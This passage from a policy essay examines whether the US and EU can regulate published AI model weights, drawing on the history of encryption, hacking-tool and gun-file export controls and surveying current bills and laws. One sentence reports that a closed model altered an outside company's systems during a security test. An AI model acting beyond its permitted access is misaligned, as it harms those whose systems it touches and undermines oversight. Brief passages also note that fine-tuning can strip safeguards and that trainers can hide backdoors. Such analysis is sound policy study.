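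Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's phone could have told the company about it without a licence. But she might have needed one to explain how to exploit the flaw, which the company's engineers often need to know, and another to discuss the method with a British colleague in her own office. She could have avoided both licences by posting the method online, because published material was still exempt, but criminals would then have seen it before the company had a repair ready.

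Google told Commerce that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The same year HP pulled out of a Tokyo contest where researchers would demonstrate attacks on phones for prize money, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's controls. After receiving hundreds of mostly hostile comments, the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information that people share to respond to an attack or for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for repairing it, or analysing it with them.

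The Commerce Department issued its own rule on hacking tools in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect the following March. A licence exception covers most sales to most countries. A company still needs a licence to sell hacking tools to the Chinese government, and it can't use the exception if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

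At every stage of this history, control ended once the material was published. Anyone can download Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks that both security testers and criminals use. The controls therefore mainly affected companies that sell their tools privately, and did little to prevent abuse even there. Hacking Team, an Italian company, held a general export licence from its government in 2015, when intruders leaked files showing it had sold to Sudan. Italy withdrew the licence the next year. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its control lists, licensed NSO Group to sell the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it on journalists.

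Neither company had to evade the system. A government can refuse a licence, but it may prefer the revenue or diplomatic favour that a sale brings. Licensing also does not prevent theft. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England.

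### Gun files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take them down while it considered whether posting them counted as exporting arms data, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to let it publish its gun files while the case went on. The court reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while files published before it lost the case would stay on foreign websites for good. This resembles an argument for restricting model weights.

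The Trump administration settled in June 2018, agreeing to allow publication and pay almost $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Wilson posted the files again on 27 July. Four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states, and in 2019 he ruled that the government had reversed its policy unlawfully. Wilson then began selling the files directly to American customers, which he could do because shipping them within the country isn't an export.

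In January 2020 the government moved most civilian guns, and the files for making them, from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Commerce exempts published material, so the move alone would have ended controls on files posted online. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said its rule "does not deregulate the transferred items" and wrote an exception to cover posted files. Under § 734.7, a posted file is still controlled if it is for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, and is ready to go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The regulation gives the example of G-code, a format that tells a machine exactly how to move.

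A book of gun drawings stays exempt, and so, apparently, does a design that someone must still convert into instructions for a machine. The State Department drew the same line in Karn's case, allowing export of the method but not of a version that a machine could use at once. A court again delayed the State Department's part of the change for gun files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, and the change took full effect on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

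The gun rule is the clearest American example of a control that still applies after the files are published. It burdens legitimate users less than the encryption rules did, because few people have a lawful need to send printable gun files abroad. But it hasn't stopped the files from spreading. In 2020 a designer in Germany, where American licensing had no bearing, released the FGC-9, a printable semi-automatic gun whose other parts come mostly from hardware shops. Rebels in Myanmar later made FGC-9s to fight the army.

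### Are a model's weights speech?

If weights are speech, an American law requiring developers to get permission before publishing them would have to meet the tests the encryption judges applied. Their reasoning doesn't fit weights neatly. Judge Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read, but people don't write weights and can't read them. Weights look more like object code, and she left open whether that is protected. Judge Nelson's description of encryption code as a tool also suits weights better than it suited Snuffle, because most people who download Kimi K3 want it to do work for them. Snuffle was fewer than four printed pages long and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

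There is also a reasonable case that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Researchers learn from them, as Cooper and colleagues did when they measured how much of a Harry Potter book Llama had memorised, and the Sixth Circuit considered whether specialists use something to exchange ideas, not whether the public can read it. The Supreme Court has also treated plain data as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of doctors' prescriptions or using them for marketing. A court might find it easier to protect Ai2, which publishes Olmo so that other scientists can study it, than a company that publishes weights to win customers.

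The answer may matter less than either side expects, because the government can regulate speech for reasons unrelated to its message. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer programs can be speech but still upheld an order against posting one that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could make a similar defence of a limit on publishing models that can help make a pathogen. Under the test the Sixth Circuit described, it would need evidence that the danger was real and that the limit would reduce it. Developers would presumably point to open models that people could already download, as Karn pointed to foreign websites.

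If Congress required a licence only for models above a stated score on a test of dangerous biology, gave officials 60 days to decide, and let developers appeal to a court, the law would meet most of Judge Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules. A law that let officials refuse a licence whenever they saw a risk to national security would have the same fault she found in those rules. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing names no pass mark, and it would need one for legal as well as practical reasons.

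Calling model weights speech could weaken the case for compulsory publication. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so a company ordered to publish its model could argue that the order compels speech. But courts let governments require factual disclosures from businesses, and the company would have to persuade them that handing over a whole product is different.

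### Does training cost make control easier?

A government that licenses an item has to find the people who make it. This was hopeless for encryption and printable guns, because one skilled person could make either at home.

| Item | What one person could do alone | What a user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Snuffle | Write the whole program | Any computer, and a hash function |
| Liberator pistol files | Design the gun with a small team or less | A 3D printer and a nail for the firing pin |
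| Kimi K3's weights | Copy or alter them, but not train such a model from scratch | A server costing roughly a million dollars |

Few companies can train a leading model, so officials can easily identify them and reach them before they publish anything. This makes the makers of large models more like Netscape and Microsoft, which obeyed the encryption rules, than like Zimmermann. No one could get around a control on K3 by exporting it as a book, either, because its 1.56 terabytes of files would fill about a billion pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters a page.

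The advantage of high training costs disappears once someone releases the weights, because only the first copy is expensive to make. A leak is enough, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model and the NSA's hacking tools. After that, the main obstacle for a criminal is the cost of running the largest models.

Training costs also fall. If the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib assume, a model that costs $1 billion today could cost about $5.5 million in five years. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford that. A licence would therefore give defenders time, which matters most in biology.

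The US government could add model weights to § 734.7, which keeps machine-ready gun files under export control even after they are published. The control it wrote for model weights in January 2025 did not cover published weights. Weights would fit the gun-file wording closely, since anyone with the hardware can load them into free software and run them at once. Such a rule would bind Meta, Nvidia and Ai2, but not Moonshot or Z.ai, which are based in China, a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Nor would it keep Chinese models from Americans, because an export licence applies to what leaves a country, not to what people there download.

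## The rules that apply to model weights

The United States has never required developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Officials studied the idea in 2024. In 2025 they wrote an export control that deliberately exempted published weights, then abandoned that control four months later. Since July 2026, some officials have worried more about the weights Americans download, because the strongest open models are Chinese. The European Union has binding rules for large models, whether or not developers publish the weights.

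### The American record up to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that the evidence on the marginal risk of open models neither justified restrictions then nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about what open models can do, judge it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict access if those signs appeared.

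The agency left later officials to choose the warning signs. The companies that warned against "premature" restrictions in July 2026 didn't specify warning signs either, but the agency at least wanted the government to keep monitoring. Some of that monitoring continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and government testers assessed Kimi K3 in 2026.

In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export control list, as item 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

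The department exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also intended to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one, since a spy gains little by stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a stronger one. In the 1990s the government had refused a similar exemption for encryption that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

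On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials complained that it burdened American companies and put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier. They objected mostly to the rule's limits on chip sales, but the decision also ended the control on closed weights.

### Proposals to keep Chinese models out

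After Moonshot published K3, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. Nvidia and a new lobby for startups led a successful campaign against the idea, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

The officials would also have had trouble finding a suitable law. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Americans need a licence to supply a company on that list, but they can still download what the company gives away.

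Huizenga's bill also mentioned a 1977 law that gives the president broader emergency economic powers. The Commerce Department used those powers in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. But since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using that law to block imports of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Americans who use K3 would surely argue that its weights, which are a file of numbers, are informational material, and no court has decided whether they are. Congress could avoid that question by passing a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025.

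Chinese models were still legal in early December 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by two House committees on American companies' dependence on these models. The committees recommended tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation, and support for American open models. Uren likes the last idea best because he thinks companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good American alternative.

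A ban would disrupt many more customers than it would have a year earlier. When Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter in 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of its tokens. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens in American requests went to open models, most of them Chinese. These figures cover different groups of users, but the shift is large. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

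The committees' evidence of danger was weaker. They warned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor supports both points, since it applies whether the trainer is in China or California. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already treats all output from its models as untrusted. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

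Representative Gabe Evans has proposed a milder measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would promote the use of American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard, but the notices would not stop anyone from downloading K3.

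Evans's bill advanced in Congress in early September. Two weeks later, Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign that either chamber has passed Evans's bill since, and it will lapse with this Congress on 3 January 2027.

### Federal tests that leave out open models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release, and in early August officials presented the details to AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that under the new guidelines, only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are expected to submit them for testing. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US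 frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines.

The tests are voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the guidelines. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the system is voluntary in name only.

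Most advocates of restriction recommend the opposite of this exemption. Tse and colleagues, for example, want a lower danger threshold for open models. Under the federal guidelines, a company whose model is unusually good at hacking can expect a government test if it sells access behind filters, but not if it publishes the weights. The exemption matters little while American open models trail the closed ones, since few would count as state of the art, but it would matter a great deal if one caught up. MacCarthy notes that Meta was planning in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.1, a closed model, had altered an outside company's systems during a security test.

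Testers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. This is a good answer to people who think testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, but this is a weaker argument because a closed developer can watch for this and cut the customer off.

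The guidelines may also have made Chinese models more attractive. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encouraged customers to adopt open models from China. In late November, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described federal policy as largely voluntary. The White House has not announced an end to the exemption, but the document is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily tell what it now contains.

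### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Congress has several proposals for mandatory rules, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

| Proposal | Main power over models | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Homeland Security Department could order a system slowed or shut down after a serious incident | In the Homeland Security Committee since July |
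| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge it in court | Under negotiation in September, with no text published |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In the Energy and Commerce Committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Officials inside companies would test models, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft |
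| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Each advanced model would need approval before release | Newly introduced |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported the terms of the Senate draft while senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills as the three serious ones and leaves out the Senate draft. John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the draft's three negotiators, are Republicans, who will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, hopes to pass it before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

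For a published model, the important difference among these powers is when officials can use them. An order to shut a model down works on a company's servers but not on copies that other people have downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their systems, but no publisher of weights can stop downloaded copies. California's legislature addressed this problem in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown switch only for copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill.

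The Kill Switch Act might not cover most open developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing for training must have cost more than $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that gives its model away may never earn that much. A large cloud company that hosts the model might, and it could at least switch off its own servers. Read literally, the revenue condition would also exempt any model in its first year.

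A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would also come too late for a published model. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Act's Democratic sponsor, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to a summary from the same office, large developers would have to publish plans covering, among other things, the security of their weights. An open developer's duty to guard its weights could last only until release.

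Rules on release fit open models better. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would decide about release while the developer still had the only copy. The SAFE AI Act would also have models tested before a company used them internally, which could reveal problems like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of that act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so an open model as capable as today's best closed ones could be published long before the rules applied.

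### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Posting weights for free download counts. The Act normally requires a developer to:

- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law;
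- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties because the public can already examine what they release. They still have to respect copyright and publish the summary. In the official template for the summary, developers name their main datasets and list the largest websites they copied text from. The summary contains less than the "data information" that the Open Source Initiative requires, but closed developers must publish it too.

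To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separately. Kimi K3's licence and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would therefore not qualify, while Mistral Large 3's Apache licence would. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model.

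The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is less capable than this suggests. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do. The developer of any model in this category has to test it, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

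The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important when a developer plans to publish a model, because problems are harder to fix after publication. Under the code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025, a signatory has to guard its weights only until it publishes or deletes them. It does not have to guard a model weaker than one the public can already download, an exception much like the one in 4E091.

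These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models released earlier. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

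The guidelines also define how much a model must be altered to count as a new one, which Amodei's testing proposal left open. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. This protects small companies that adapt open models, but it also exempts almost everyone who would remove a model's safeguards, since that can take only minutes.

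### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents. Publishing weights doesn't exempt a developer, because the Act defines deploying a model to include letting others modify or copy it. The Act makes one allowance for openness, which is that the plan has to explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights but not its released ones.

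New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A developer can therefore release a dangerous model if its published plan allows it.

Another California law, AB 2013, affects many more open developers. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI model to Californians to publish a summary of the training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan points out that the law applies to developers of any size, from volunteers to the largest companies. Trahan's original proposal with Obernolte would have overridden AB 2013 and limited reporting to frontier developers, exempting "open source-developers". The wording leaves unclear whether a company that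 published a frontier model would be exempt.

Congress may override some of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

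### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model and publishes its weights under the Apache licence in January 2027. A common estimate of the operations needed for training multiplies the number of weights the model uses at a time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. If the model uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the total is:

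6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The model is above the European threshold but well below the American ones. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens.

| Subject | European Union | United States, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ | United States, above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notify the Commission within two weeks | None | Register with New York |
| Safety tests | Test for systemic risks and reduce them | None required | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
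| Documents | Give them to regulators on request and to companies building on the model | None | Publish a report on each new model |
| Training data | Publish a summary and a copyright policy | Publish a summary (California) | Publish a summary (California) |
| Security | Protect the weights until release | None | Describe the protection in the plan |
| Incidents | Report serious ones | None | Report critical ones |
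| Audit | The Act doesn't require one | None | Yearly from 2028 (Illinois) |

The company needs no government licence to publish in the United States or Europe. At the smaller size, its only AI-specific duty in the United States is California's training data summary, which applies because Californians will use the model. In Europe it could be fined up to $60 million. California's frontier law, which wouldn't apply, has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

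The company could try to avoid the European duties by excluding Europe from its licence. According to the guidelines, a European firm that then built a product on the model would take on the developer's duties. It would have to assess the risks of a model it did not train, without the developer's records, so most firms would probably choose another model.

Suppose a stranger in Brazil downloads the weights, trains away the refusals and posts the result. He would take on the developer's duties under the European rule only if he used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and removing the refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The American company has to report any serious incident it learns about, but it can't switch off his copy.

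### Who can be reached once copies are abroad

A government can easily find a developer like this one, which has offices and a bank account. But the developer can do little to limit the spread of the weights after publishing them, so officials who want to do so have to turn to the websites that host the files, the cloud companies that rent out chips, or the users.

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad" would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though criminals still get them. Most people who want a model go to a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon, and American law can reach both. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where few businesses would look for them.

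He is right about ordinary customers, but the argument for restriction is mainly about other people, such as someone planning to make a pathogen, who needs only one copy. That person could download K3's 1.56 terabytes in about 35 hours over a 100-megabit connection, from a file-sharing network that no company runs. A ban would protect against careless users and casual criminals and deter some of the rest.

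The TikTok law shows how Congress might place the duty on hosts. It forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app, with a penalty of $5,000 for each user they served, and did not punish users. On similar terms, a site that let 10,000 Americans download a banned model would owe $50 million, which few sites would risk. But the government repeatedly put off enforcing the TikTok law after it took effect, so officials may not enforce even a severe penalty.

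Hosts can do some of this work with little computing. They can use a hash function to fingerprint each uploaded file and block any that matches a banned model. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this catches only exact copies. Casper and colleagues found that looking for altered versions takes a great deal of computing. A reasonable rule would require sites to block the exact files an official names and to remove altered copies when someone reports them. American copyright law works in roughly this way, protecting sites that take down infringing files on request.

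Cloud companies matter most for the biggest models, because few criminals own a server that can run one. But cloud companies normally don't inspect what their customers run, and hospitals and banks choose rented machines partly for that privacy. Requiring cloud companies to inspect everything would end that privacy for all customers. Requiring them only to confirm the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model would affect fewer people, but it wouldn't cover small models or people who own their hardware.

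American officials can regulate some foreign cloud companies through the chips they use. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Such controls can slow the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips, but they do much less to stop people running existing ones. By May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If all were as powerful as Nvidia's H200, they could have run at least 55,000 copies of K3, at Raymond's upper estimate of 16 chips each.

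Legal duties on users make sense only for users whom officials can identify and supervise. A government can forbid its own agencies to use an untested model, or require a power company to show that it has checked the model that runs its grid. It can't enforce a general ban on private individuals using untested models without searching their computers, and anyone planning an attack is already breaking more serious laws.

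The remaining problem is a developer abroad who publishes a dangerous model. MacCarthy wants the United States to negotiate with China over narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons, and to let models into the American market only if they pass a safety test. The test requirement would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since its licence lets it charge the large American companies that host K3, but it wouldn't influence a developer with no American customers.
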